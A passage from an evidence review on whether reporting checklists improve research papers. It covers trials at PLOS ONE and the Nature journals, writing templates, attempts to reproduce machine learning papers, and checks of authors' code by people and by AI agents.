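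Some of the low scores reflect a poor fit between CONSORT-AI and the technology. The guideline's developers had in mind systems that analyse medical images and similar data, for which a team can set a minimum quality in advance. One item asks how the team handled poor-quality input. None of the 72 reports to which it applied described this fully, but in most of these trials the input was whatever a patient or doctor typed into a chat. The guideline also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers, and only 20 of the 74 reports included the prompt.

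## What happened when checklists were tested against a comparison group?

In a large randomised trial at *PLOS ONE*, authors who had to complete a checklist reported hardly more information than authors who didn't. But when the Nature journals introduced a checklist for life science papers, reporting improved far more there than at other journals. Both results come mainly from papers about animal experiments, and the journals handled their checklists very differently.

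### The *PLOS ONE* trial

ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) is a 20-item guideline from 2010 for reporting experiments on live animals. Many journals endorse it, apparently to little effect. Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues (2018), in *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd*, examined 236 papers on animal welfare, anaesthesia and pain relief. Between 2009 and 2015, the share of items that papers fully reported rose from 55.3% to 60.5% in five journals that supported ARRIVE, and from 51.8% to 60.2% in two that did not.

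*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger measure at *PLOS ONE*, which already encouraged authors to follow ARRIVE. Between March and June 2015, the team randomly assigned 1,689 submissions. For 845, the journal told authors that they had to complete the ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where each item appeared, before their paper could proceed. The other 844 went through the usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial.

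The journal did not strictly enforce the checklist requirement. If authors ignored two requests for the checklist, the journal processed their paper anyway, and 31 of the 332 authors in the checklist group whose papers were accepted never sent it. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers.

*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the papers, 340 without the request and 332 with it. (The abstract gives the total as 762, but its two groups add up to 672.) Two trained assessors who did not know which group a paper was in then scored it using 108 questions, which divided the guideline into 38 subitems. A third person settled their disagreements.

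No paper in either group met all 38 subitems. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant ones in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other, a difference of about one subitem. Only one subitem clearly improved: husbandry, such as the animals' food, temperature and hours of light, which 74.1% of papers reported with the checklist and 52.1% without. The request also increased the median time from submission until an academic editor took on the paper, from 9 days to 13.

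### Was full compliance too strict a test?

Hair and colleagues' main outcome was full compliance, meaning that a paper reported all 38 subitems. This outcome could hardly have shown an effect. Even if every paper had a 90% chance of reporting each subitem, independently of the others, only about 2% of papers would report all 38 (0.9³⁸). Just one of the 672 papers fully reported the subitem on the animals' characteristics and health before the experiment, so at most one could have complied fully, however much the checklist improved reporting of the other subitems.

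The results for single subitems are more informative. The checklist group did better on 29 of the 38, worse on six and the same on three. Its average advantage was about 2.4 percentage points, or 1.9 excluding husbandry. This suggests that the checklist had a small effect on many subitems, but all 38 results come from the same papers, so they are not independent evidence.

The trial was too small to confirm gains of that size in individual subitems. The researchers tested 38 subitems, so they set a strict significance threshold for each. With about 335 papers per group, they could reliably detect a rise of roughly 15 percentage points in a subitem that a third of papers reported, but not a rise of 5 points.

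Reporting of randomisation improved more than the scoring showed, because ARRIVE covers randomisation and blinding in a single subitem and few papers reported both. Scored separately, 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether animals were randomly assigned to treatments, compared with 29.1% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 20 percentage points. Blinding hardly differed, at 19.2% and 18.8%. Sample size calculations appeared in 7.6% and 3.5% of papers, and information on excluded animals in 14.5% and 12.6%. The researchers had not planned these separate comparisons, so the result for randomisation needs confirmation.

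Like hardware at NeurIPS, husbandry is easy to report, but so is blinding, which hardly changed.

### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013 the Nature journals began to require a checklist for life science papers, with ten items on the experiments, statistics, materials, data and code. Authors had to say where in the paper each item appeared. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) is a controlled study of the policy's effects. Macleod worked on both this study and the *PLOS ONE* trial.

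Someone hired by the publisher selected 448 papers from the Nature journals, about half of them submitted before the change. An independent researcher matched each one with a paper on a similar topic that another publisher had released around the same time. She removed dates, authors' names and other clues before the assessors read the papers.

The main outcome covered four items that a 2012 consensus statement had identified as the most important for judging an animal experiment: randomisation, blinding, the choice of sample size and the exclusion of animals from the analysis. For the first three, papers got credit for stating whether the precaution was taken, even if it wasn't.

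| Papers with animal experiments that reported | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 10% | 68% | 6% | 12% |
| Blinding | 6% | 63% | 2% | 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% | 64% | 1% | 3% |
| Exclusions | 14% | 31% | 10% | 12% |
| All four | 0% (0 of 203) | 16% (31 of 189) | 1% (1 of 164) | 1% (1 of 189) |

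After subtracting the change at other journals, reporting improved by between 52 and 59 percentage points for randomisation, blinding and sample size, and by about 15 points for exclusions. These effects are much larger than any in the *PLOS ONE* trial. The share of papers reporting all four items still fell far short of the researchers' original target of 80%, but that target was very demanding because, if the items were independent, papers would have to report each one about 94% of the time to reach it.

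Most authors complied by reporting that they had not used blinding or calculated a sample size. Of the 115 papers that addressed blinding after the change, 42 reported that the researchers were blinded and 73 reported that they were not. For sample size, 27 papers described a calculation and 90 reported that there was none. Readers can now see a weakness that authors would previously have left out, but disclosing it does not make the experiments stronger.

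The share of papers that reported actually using blinding also rose, from 4% to 23%, and the share with a sample size calculation rose from 2% to 15%. Some teams may have improved their methods, but it is more likely that most disclosed something they had already done, because they completed the form when their experiments were largely over.

The checklist had less effect on other items. Among papers with animal experiments, the share that gave exact sample sizes rose from 46% to 69%, and the share that said whether they had checked the assumptions behind their statistical tests rose from 9% to 27%. For experiments on cells, the share reporting recent tests for mycoplasma, bacteria that often contaminate cell cultures, rose from 1% to 26%, while the share in other journals stayed at 1%. The researchers found no significant change in the availability of computer code, but only 14 of the earlier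 papers and 24 of the later ones had code to share, so they could have missed a large effect.

#### How good was the comparison?

The matched papers came from 198 journals. Most supplied only one paper, while *PLOS ONE* supplied the most, with 47. Few of these journals had the Nature journals' staff or selectivity, and the researchers say that their results do not show an improvement over similar papers in similar journals. About 70% of the Nature papers had a senior author in the United States, compared with roughly 40% of the matched papers. The papers in most pairs appeared within six months of each other, but one paper, from 1995, was almost 18 years older than its partner.

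Before looking at the data, the researchers also changed their test of success from reaching 80% to any rise in the share of papers reporting all four items. They disclosed the change, and it does not affect the figures in the table. A more serious concern is that reporting may already have been improving. When they fitted trends to three-month periods, reporting of most items seemed to be rising at both groups of journals, and sample size was the only item that improved just at the Nature journals. These periods contained too few papers to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise with much confidence. Still, a general trend can hardly explain gains of more than 50 points at the Nature journals when the other journals gained 6 or less.

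In *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017) compared *Nature* with *Cell*, a much closer match. *Cell* publishes similar research, has similar prestige and recommended that authors report much the same information, but had no checklist. The researchers read 20 animal papers from each journal published in early 2013 and 20 from each published in early 2015.

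| Papers that reported | *Nature*, 2013 | *Nature*, 2015 | *Cell*, 2013 | *Cell*, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 15% | 85% | 5% | 0% |
| Blinding | 35% | 100% | 5% | 30% |
| Sample size calculation | 5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Each group had only 20 papers, so one paper moves a figure by 5 percentage points, but the contrast is too large for a few papers to explain. Prestige alone is also an unlikely explanation, since *Cell* was prestigious too and improved only on blinding. As in the larger study, in roughly half of the papers that complied, the team reported that it had not taken the precaution. Han and colleagues see this as a sign that authors answered honestly.

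### Why did the results differ?

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. On the Nature form, "we did not calculate a sample size" was a complete answer that a team could add to any paper. If we count only papers with an actual calculation, the rise was 13 points at the Nature journals and 4 points in the *PLOS ONE* trial. That difference is much smaller than the 60-point rise in the first table suggests.

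The journals also differed in several other ways:

| | *PLOS ONE* trial | Nature journals |
|---|---|---|
| When authors had to complete the form | Just after submission | During revision |
| Advance notice | None | The form was online |
| Follow-up | Up to two requests for the form, no check of the paper | Editors worked with authors |
| Length | 38 subitems | 10 items |
| Papers covered | A random half of the animal studies | All life science papers |

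#### Follow-up by editors

Follow-up has the best experimental support. In the *BMJ Open* trial, a PhD student checked one group of papers against eight CONSORT items and requested whatever was missing. All 24 teams had already submitted a checklist, but before review their papers reported only about 4.6 of the eight items on average. The two groups differed only in whether someone checked the papers, so Blanco and colleagues came close to testing the step that *PLOS ONE* left out. Authors revised nine of the unchecked papers, but only three improved, and most of those improvements followed comments from ordinary reviewers.

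That trial was small, and Speich and colleagues found no clear benefit from asking ordinary reviewers to check. We also don't know how strictly the Nature editors enforced their checklist, because the researchers never saw the completed copies. The editors may have accepted incomplete reporting, or they may have judged the papers more generously than the assessors did.

Journals can also fail to follow up when a compulsory checklist is missing. *BMJ Open* required a CONSORT checklist for every randomised trial, but four of the 28 trial reports that Blanco and colleagues saw go out for review had no checklist.

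#### Timing

Sources disagree about the stage at which *Nature* required its checklist. Han and colleagues confirmed with the journal's editors that authors had to complete it before peer review and update it with each revision, while *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* puts the requirement at revision.

Introducing a checklist at revision is not enough to make it work, even though authors may well be more cooperative when publication is within reach. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial at 46 medical journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Editors sent authors to a website when asking them to revise their papers. Half received a CONSORT checklist tailored to their type of trial, with instructions to submit it to the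 editor. The others received only a tool for drawing the CONSORT flow diagram.

Revised papers reported 51% of the selected items with the checklist and 47% without it, a difference of 4 points (95% interval −2 to 10). The researchers had hoped for a difference of 15 points. They had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mostly because they did not report randomised trials. About a fifth of the remaining authors chose the wrong CONSORT extensions or missed one they needed. The researchers also could not record whether authors sent the completed checklist to the editor, so this trial, too, tested a form with little follow-up.

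#### Length and the choice of journal

Nobody seems to have tested a short checklist against a long one with all else equal. Hair and colleagues recommend fewer items, partly because even their trained assessors often disagreed about what some ARRIVE questions required. Two assessors agreed no more often than chance would predict on whether a paper specified its unit of analysis. The email to reviewers in the trials by Speich and colleagues had only ten items, so brevity alone is evidently not enough to make a checklist effective.

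The role of the journal is just as uncertain. An author revising a paper for *Nature* has a lot to lose by ignoring an editor, and may respond to a request they would neglect elsewhere. The comparison with *Cell* shows that prestige doesn't improve reporting without a checklist, but it doesn't show whether a checklist works equally well at less prestigious journals. Finding out would require using the same form and procedure at journals of different standing.

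#### A trial of papers or a change of policy

Random assignment makes the *PLOS ONE* result a more trustworthy estimate of what happens when a journal sends authors an unexpected form. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a permanent requirement, which authors can prepare for by keeping better records or planning a blinded experiment. The Nature study could capture the effects of that preparation, but also the effects of anything else the publisher did at the time to promote better reporting.

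Neither result applies directly to NeurIPS, which has features of both cases. Like the Nature journals, it has a permanent checklist and accepts an honest No, but like *PLOS ONE*, it does not systematically check the answers. The conference could estimate the value of follow-up by randomly selecting accepted papers for an editorial check before the final version is due.

### Helping authors while they write

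Authors receive a submission checklist when they consider the paper finished. *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which researchers compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist during submission. Only five authors added anything to their methods sections. Those five papers went from reporting 63% of the items to 74%.

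Several teams have built reporting guidelines into the document that authors write in. In *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial* (2015), Barnes, Boutron and colleagues gave 41 master's and doctoral students the protocols of real trials and four hours to write six parts of a methods section. For three randomly chosen parts, the students saw the relevant CONSORT items above the text box, with bullet points on what to include and an example. For the other three, they saw only an empty text box. Completeness scores averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it, a difference of 2.1 points (1.5 to 2.7).

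This is strong evidence that prompts can help people write more complete descriptions, at least under supervision. The students had nothing else to do for four hours, few had written about a trial before, and two researchers ran the session. Even so, the tool did not clearly improve the parts on blinding and outcomes.

Struthers and colleagues randomly assigned 130 people who were writing up their own research to receive either a Word template with a reporting guideline's items built in or a recommendation of which guideline to use. They promised everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript, but only 41 people sent one, and the researchers could analyse 37. Papers fully reported 57% of the items with the template and 50% without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 18 points, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect, or slight harm. With 72%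 of the participants missing from the analysis, the two groups may also no longer be comparable.

The free check may have had more effect than the template. Of the 19 participants who answered a later survey, 18 had received their feedback before submitting to a journal, and all 18 said they had changed the paper in response. The researchers did not compare versions of the papers to confirm this, and people who found the feedback useful were probably more likely to answer the survey. But the answers are consistent with the *BMJ Open* result, in which authors acted on specific requests about their own papers.

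Templates may have more influence when authors use them before the research begins. Blanco, Donadio and Cadellans-Arróniz (2024), in *Enhancing reporting through structure*, gave physiotherapy students in Barcelona a template for planning a randomised trial, with headings from the SPIRIT guideline. The 17 protocols from that year reported an average of 8.24 out of ten selected items, compared with 6.35 in 17 protocols from the year before. Adjusted for language and submission date, the difference was 1.79 items (0.58 to 3.00). Eight of the later protocols properly covered possible harms to patients, compared with none of the earlier ones.

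The two groups were different classes of students, so the template may not explain the whole improvement. The students were also writing a thesis for a mark, so they had a reason to fill in the headings, and a busy researcher may not have one. But a student who reaches a heading on how to conceal the treatment assignments can still choose a method, whereas an author who finds the same question on a submission form can only describe what the team did.

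## Does fuller reporting make results easier to reproduce?

Researchers who try to reproduce machine learning papers succeed more often when they have the authors' code and data, and a clear description also seems to help. But the evidence comes from a few small studies, mostly of papers older than the conference checklists, and none tested the effect of requiring authors to complete a checklist.

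### From a full description to a correct result

A paper can describe an experiment in full even if no one has repeated it. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), for example, judges the text of papers by whether it contains enough information to make reproduction possible "in principle". The text may also be untrue. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that an author who invented the results could still answer Yes to every question on the NeurIPS checklist.

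Releasing code doesn't guarantee that results can be reproduced either, because the code may not match the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe released code that leaves out the tricks behind the published score, such as combining the predictions of several models.

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them have leaked into a new model's training data. The new model answers all 200 correctly, along with 70% of the other 800, so it scores 76%. An older model that was not trained on any of them scores 73%. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data will again find that the new model is 3 points better, although it is 3 points worse on questions that neither model was trained on.

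Hicsonmez and colleagues list other ways to misuse a test set, such as checking the test score during training to decide when to stop. They don't estimate how common these practices are.

Rerunning a paper's code also does not expose a weak baseline, meaning an older method that the authors ran badly. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, cite a 2018 study of language models in which a standard older design beat more recent ones once researchers trained it properly. Rerunning the newer papers' code would not have revealed this, because the code would have run the same badly trained version of the older design.

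### Rebuilding 255 papers without the code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the largest manual attempt to reproduce machine learning papers. Working alone, Raff tried to program the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his version confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway. For example, if a paper claimed that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%).

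Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones went with success.

| Feature | Linked to success? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Yes | below 10⁻²³ |
| Hyperparameters stated | Yes | 0.000008 |
| Pseudocode | Yes, but not simply | 0.0002 |
| Code released | No clear link | 0.21 |
| Computing hardware stated | No clear link | 0.26 |
| Year of publication | No clear link | 0.96 |

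Readability was most strongly linked to whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff measured it by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program, and he reproduced all 45 papers that needed only one reading. This measure is partly circular, since people reread a paper when they are stuck. The result for hyperparameters is more useful for judging checklists, because conferences request much the same information that Raff required for full credit: either the final values or both the range searched and the method of choosing.

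Pseudocode helped when it was nearly as detailed as real code. Papers with only a terse list of steps tended to be harder to read than papers with no pseudocode, so a Yes to a question about pseudocode is weak evidence that it will help anyone.

Raff deliberately avoided using released code, so the result for released code suggests only that authors who released it did not describe their methods noticeably better or worse than others. It doesn't show that code is useless.

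The hardware result is a bigger problem for checklists, because growth in reporting at NeurIPS after 2019 accelerated most for hardware. Naming the processor can still help readers judge how much computing power a rerun would need. That matters because Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, even though he had access to one.

Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. He probably wrote mainly when he was struggling to reproduce a paper, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the others. The replies may have supplied missing details, but authors who answer emails may also write clearer papers. Raff also suggests that a reply may have made him try harder.

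Raff didn't record why each attempt failed. From memory, he said the main reasons were unclear notation, missing steps, mathematical derivations left to the reader and unstated hyperparameters, and he rarely suspected that a result was false. If he was right, fuller reporting would have let him reproduce many of the papers he couldn't. But someone else might have struggled with different papers, and many of the papers Raff tried came from areas he already knew well.

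### What the authors' code adds

Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the remaining 22. They used the authors' materials where they could find them, but did not contact the authors.

| Materials available | Papers attempted | Reproduced at least in part | Rate | 95% interval |
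|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 | 86% | 49% to 97% |
| Data only | 15 | 5 | 33% | 15% to 58% |

The Wilson intervals for these proportions are so wide that they overlap. If code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). It is plausible that code helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The team also used a lenient definition of "reproduced", under which a paper qualified if a single experiment led to the same conclusion as the original. For the six reproduced papers with code, the team completed only 21 of 59 experiments, and 20 of those agreed with the paper. For one of the six, it completed one experiment out of ten.

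Five of the ten failures among the data-only papers produced no result, so they don't contradict the original findings. The team ran out of time on three of these papers and found the descriptions in the other two too vague to follow. Writing a program from scratch takes many hours, so the study partly measured how much time having the code saves. Saving time is a real benefit, but needing 60 hours to reproduce a paper doesn't make its findings false.

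Gundersen and colleagues also recorded the problems they met, and concluded that documenting data matters more than documenting code. They failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, or any of the four that didn't explain how the data was split. They succeeded with all four papers for which they noted unspecified random seeds.

The second half of that conclusion is weak. The team could find most faults in code only when a paper's authors had shared their code, and it nearly always managed to reproduce those papers anyway. The statistical model behind the ranking also used 20 kinds of problem to explain the outcomes of 22 papers, so it could have fit almost any pattern, and the team had no further papers to test it on.

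The study's finding on hyperparameters differs from Raff's, since the team reproduced four of the six papers that did not state them. Code may explain the difference, because it often contains the settings that a paper leaves out.

### The estimated rise from 28% to 64%

Coakley and colleagues used these two success rates to estimate how much published AI research could be reproduced. For each year, they multiplied the share of papers with open code and data by 86% and the share with only open data by 33%, then added the results.

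| | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code and open data | 11% | 64% |
| Open data only | 57% | 27% |
| No open data | 32% | 9% |
| Calculation | 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 | 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 |
| Estimated reproducibility | 28% | 64% |

(It is a coincidence that 64% is both the share of 2024 papers with open code and data and the final estimate.)

The shares come from tens of thousands of papers, but the two rates come from 22. The estimate for 2024 falls to 35% with the low ends of both intervals and rises to 78% with the high ends. For 2014, the range is 14% to 44%. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain and say the two rates were the best they could find.

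Most of the estimated rise depends on the gap between the reproduction rates for papers with and without code. If code made no difference and half of all papers with open data could be reproduced, as in the full sample of 22, the estimate would rise from 34% to 46%, a third of the published increase.

Coakley and colleagues describe papers with private data as excluded, but these papers remain in the denominator and so are counted as failures. Removing them completely changes the estimates to 42% and 70%, and reduces the rise from 36 points to about 29.

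The calculation also assumes that the rates stayed the same for a decade and apply to ordinary papers as well as famous ones. In 2014 few teams shared code, and those that did may have been unusually careful. Most teams now share it, some probably with less care, which would lower the rate of successful reproduction. Better software may have raised that rate.

The two studies also differ in what they count as code. Gundersen and colleagues had the code itself, whereas Coakley and colleagues gave credit for a link or a statement in the paper. If 30% of the 2024 papers credited with code had no usable code, the estimate would drop to about 54%.

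The figures are therefore an expected rise in reproducibility, not a measured one, calculated by applying rates from older papers to a measured rise in sharing. They also don't measure the effect of checklists, since sharing was already rising before the first one. The formula includes only code and data, so the estimate would stay the same even if a checklist led every author to report seeds, error bars and hardware.

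### Rerunning papers from 2026

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested released code more directly in *ReproBridge*. They drew a random sample of 50 ICML 2026 spotlight papers with code, then dropped 14 because of missing materials, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. Five people then reran the main results of the other 36, working separately and with help from AI coding agents.

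| Outcome | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published number matched | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Code ran but gave an incompatible number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, software conflicts or bugs blocked the run | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

A published score counted as a match if it fell within the range where a further run should land 95% of the time, judging from the five reruns. The range always extended at least 1% either side of the reruns' average. Noisy experiments have wider ranges, so a match is weaker evidence that the result was reproduced. For 328 of the matches, the highest and lowest reruns differed by more than 10% of the published score.

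This rate isn't directly comparable with the 86% because it is based on individual results, while Gundersen and colleagues counted a whole paper as a success if one experiment agreed. Still, nearly three in ten results did not match the published ones, even though the sample included only selected papers whose authors had released code.

One of these papers shows that a Yes about code can be truthful even when the released code does not reproduce the result. The released program gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. In one run, the model's loss (a measure of its error, where lower is better) was 8.9. After a repair it was 2.3, in line with the paper. The published result held up, but a reader who ran the code as released would have concluded that it did not.

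AI agents also depend heavily on what authors release. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *RECLAIM* that the best agents reproduced 41% of NeurIPS 2025 papers that came with code, data and trained models, and 15% of those without code.

### Better documentation or a ready-made environment?

In all of these studies, authors chose what to share, so good documentation may just reflect a careful team. Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, came closer to an experiment. They chose ten methods from computational social science, such as topic modelling and sentiment analysis, and prepared a version of each with documentation that followed a checklist. They also found a similar program for each method on a public site and left its documentation unchanged. They confirmed in advance that all 20 programs ran from start to finish.

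Participants had basic programming skills, and each tried to run one method while a moderator watched. They could search the web or ask a chatbot. One group used the public programs and another used the checklist versions. A third group used the checklist versions in an environment that opened in a browser with the necessary software already installed.

| | Original documentation | Checklist documentation | Checklist documentation and ready-made environment |
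|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Completed the task | 72.2% | 84.2% | 90.0% |
| Average time (minutes) | 54.5 | 59.6 | 48.7 |
| Errors in all sessions | 65 | 55 | 8 |
| Had to make major changes to the code | 55.6% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Could compare their output with a reference | 22.2% | 63.2% | 20.0% |

The completion rates rise in the expected order, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). The gap between the first two groups is 12 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −14 to 38, so the study can't rule out either a large benefit or some harm.

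The ready-made environment significantly reduced errors caused by the programs and their instructions, such as missing files and outdated software. The checklist documentation alone did not significantly reduce these errors (p = 0.49), despite the abstract's claim of a substantial reduction. Wang and colleagues saw a related benefit with AI agents, whose average success rose from 76.4% to 92.6% when they received repaired code, a working environment, launch scripts and a guide.

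The one failure in the third group happened because the online environment ran out of memory. More participants had trouble telling whether their output was right, and only two of the ten could compare it with a reference. Momeni and colleagues explain that several methods came without example results or a clear explanation of their scores. That can't fully explain the fall from 63%, since both groups drew on the same set of documented methods, but with only ten people the mix of methods may have differed by chance.

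The researchers assigned methods at random within each group of programs, but the study was not a randomised controlled trial. The public programs differed from the checklist versions in more than their documentation, and the ready-made environment came in a later phase. The researchers tested whether people could run a method and get output, not whether a published finding held up.

Even so, the difference between the second and third groups matters for checklists. Authors can answer a question about software by listing what they used, but the reader still has to install it all and resolve the conflicts. The participants with a ready-made environment skipped most of that work. A conference that wanted the same benefit would have to ask authors for a runnable environment.

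### Do Yes answers predict successful reproduction?

No published study appears to have compared authors' checklist answers with the outcomes of attempts to reproduce their papers. Momeni and colleagues observe that researchers mostly evaluate checklists by the quality of reporting.

The closest evidence comes from Magnusson and colleagues' analysis of reproducibility ratings, which reviewers estimated without testing the results. On average, answering Yes to a checklist item was associated with a rating only 0.04 points above the mean on the five-point scale, and answering No with a rating 0.04 points below it.

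In 2019, NeurIPS collected checklist answers for every submission and ran its public reproducibility challenge, so it had the data for a proper comparison of reproduction rates by checklist answer. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the challenge covered 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers. With a sample of that size, if authors had split evenly between Yes and No on a question, researchers could have reliably detected a gap of about 21 percentage points in the reproduction rate. Researchers could now make the same comparison with the 100 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues tested, since NeurIPS publishes the checklist with each paper.

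A comparison like this could show which checklist answers deserve a reader's attention, but not whether asking the questions makes results easier to reproduce. To test that, a conference would have to randomly vary what it asks authors, then pay someone to rerun the papers' experiments.

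## Does checking code and data work better than asking authors about them?

When one conference ran its authors' code before publication in 2026, it found something to fix or explain in 10 of 36 papers, although the authors had already completed a detailed checklist. Checking can find faults that a checklist misses. But no machine learning conference seems to have compared checked papers with papers that got only a checklist, so we don't know how much checking improves the final papers.

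"Checking" covers several procedures, and a paper can pass one and fail another:

| What someone checks | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The answers against the text | The paper contains what the authors said it contains | The text may be untrue |
| Whether the files exist and the code runs | Others can use the code | The output may differ from the paper |
| The code against the paper's description | The authors programmed the method they describe | The published numbers may come from another version |
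| New output against the published numbers | The code gives the reported result | The experiment may be badly designed |
| The published numbers against a sealed record of the original run | The authors did not change the numbers afterwards | The design may be bad, or the program may print invented numbers |

### Comparing the answers with the text

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, describe the assistant that NeurIPS offered authors in 2024. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the language model GPT-4 received the paper and its authors' answer and justification, then returned comments and a score of 1 (no issues), 0.5 (minor improvements) or 0 (critical issues). Only the paper's authors saw the results.

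The assistant received 234 submissions, covering at most 194 different papers because authors submitted 40 papers twice. In a follow-up survey with 78 responses, over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and over 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52 respondents) and too strict (14 of 52).

These figures probably overstate how useful the assistant was. The organisers recruited volunteers through a blog post eight days before the abstract deadline, which would mainly attract authors who already cared about the checklist or liked the idea of AI feedback. The survey received one response for every three submissions, and satisfied users may have been more willing to answer. The study also had no control group. Authors revise their papers in the last days before a deadline anyway, and Goldberg and colleagues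 say they can't attribute the changes to the assistant.

When authors resubmitted a paper, their justifications tended to be much longer. They may have added missing details, or they may have learned which answers the assistant rated well. In a separate test, the researchers had an AI system rewrite the justifications but not the papers, and the assistant's scores became significantly more lenient. A conference that used such scores to accept or reject papers would give authors a reason to polish their justifications.

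### Checking that the code exists and runs

Many computer science conferences outside machine learning offer artefact evaluation, which is usually optional. Volunteers try out the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges to those that meet certain standards. SPLASH, a conference on programming languages and software, tells authors that almost all artefacts typically earn at least one badge, so papers without one mostly come from teams that did not take part.

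Baek and Pradel (2026) say in *Artisan* that checking code and data by hand is labour-intensive, and that conferences therefore do it only once and only for some papers. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reviewers had no explicit threshold for acceptance and made inconsistent decisions across conferences and years.

The best evidence on whether artefact evaluation changes what authors share is discouraging. Olszewski and colleagues examined nearly 750 machine learning papers at four leading security conferences, in a study cited by Keita and Homan in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. Only 40% of the papers came with artefacts, and 44% of those artefacts ran, so about 18% of all the papers had artefacts that ran. They found no statistically significant improvement after the conferences set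 up evaluation committees, though a small improvement remains possible. The evaluation was also optional and happened after papers were accepted, so the result is weak evidence about what a compulsory check would do.

### Reading the code

Code may run and still not do what the paper describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers with their code. All the papers came from a conference with a compulsory checklist.

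The researchers could retrieve code for 87 papers. The agent listed places where the code and the paper disagreed, and a separate pass then tried to refute each finding. That left 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. The system rated 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the program. The agent found the code behind every traced result for only 8% of papers.

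Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of the findings. They considered 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial or possibly incorrect, so false alarms seem to be rare. This test doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed.

The 8% also doesn't show that the other authors answered their checklists falsely. NeurIPS asks whether the code and instructions are sufficient to reproduce the *main* experimental results, so a team can truthfully answer Yes while leaving out the code for a minor table.

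### The STAI-X audit

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further and ran the code. Their audit covered 36 accepted papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference, which would not publish a paper in its proceedings until the authors had resolved any problems. It worked as follows:

1. The authors completed a row of a checklist for each experimental figure or table in the main text. They named the script and the exact command, the expected output, the running time and how closely a new run should match. They also stated whether others could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any gap.
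2. An AI agent spent up to 30 minutes on each result. It looked for the relevant code, ran what it could and compared the output with the paper. (People compared the figures.)
3. A second agent reviewed this evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything, given what they had declared.
4. Human reviewers approved each request before the authors saw it.
5. The authors explained or repaired the problem, an agent checked their response, and human reviewers decided whether to close the issue.

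Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper that reports root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The agent runs the paper's script and gets 0.64 and 0.36, because the script never takes the square root. After the paper's authors add that step, the output matches the reported errors.

The real audit covered 133 results:

| | Results | Authors needed to act | No action needed |
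|---|---|---|---|
| The code produced output | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| The code produced no output | 85 | 17 | 68 |

In 68 of 85 cases, a failed run led to no request to the authors, often because the failure came from the limits of the audit or from a restriction the authors had already disclosed. The agents flagged a result only if the evidence showed a significant problem that the authors could address. For example, the authors are not at fault if a five-hour experiment can't finish in a 30-minute check. In one such case, however, the authors did get a request because the agent noticed that the core code was missing. In the three cases where the code ran and the authors still had to act, the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

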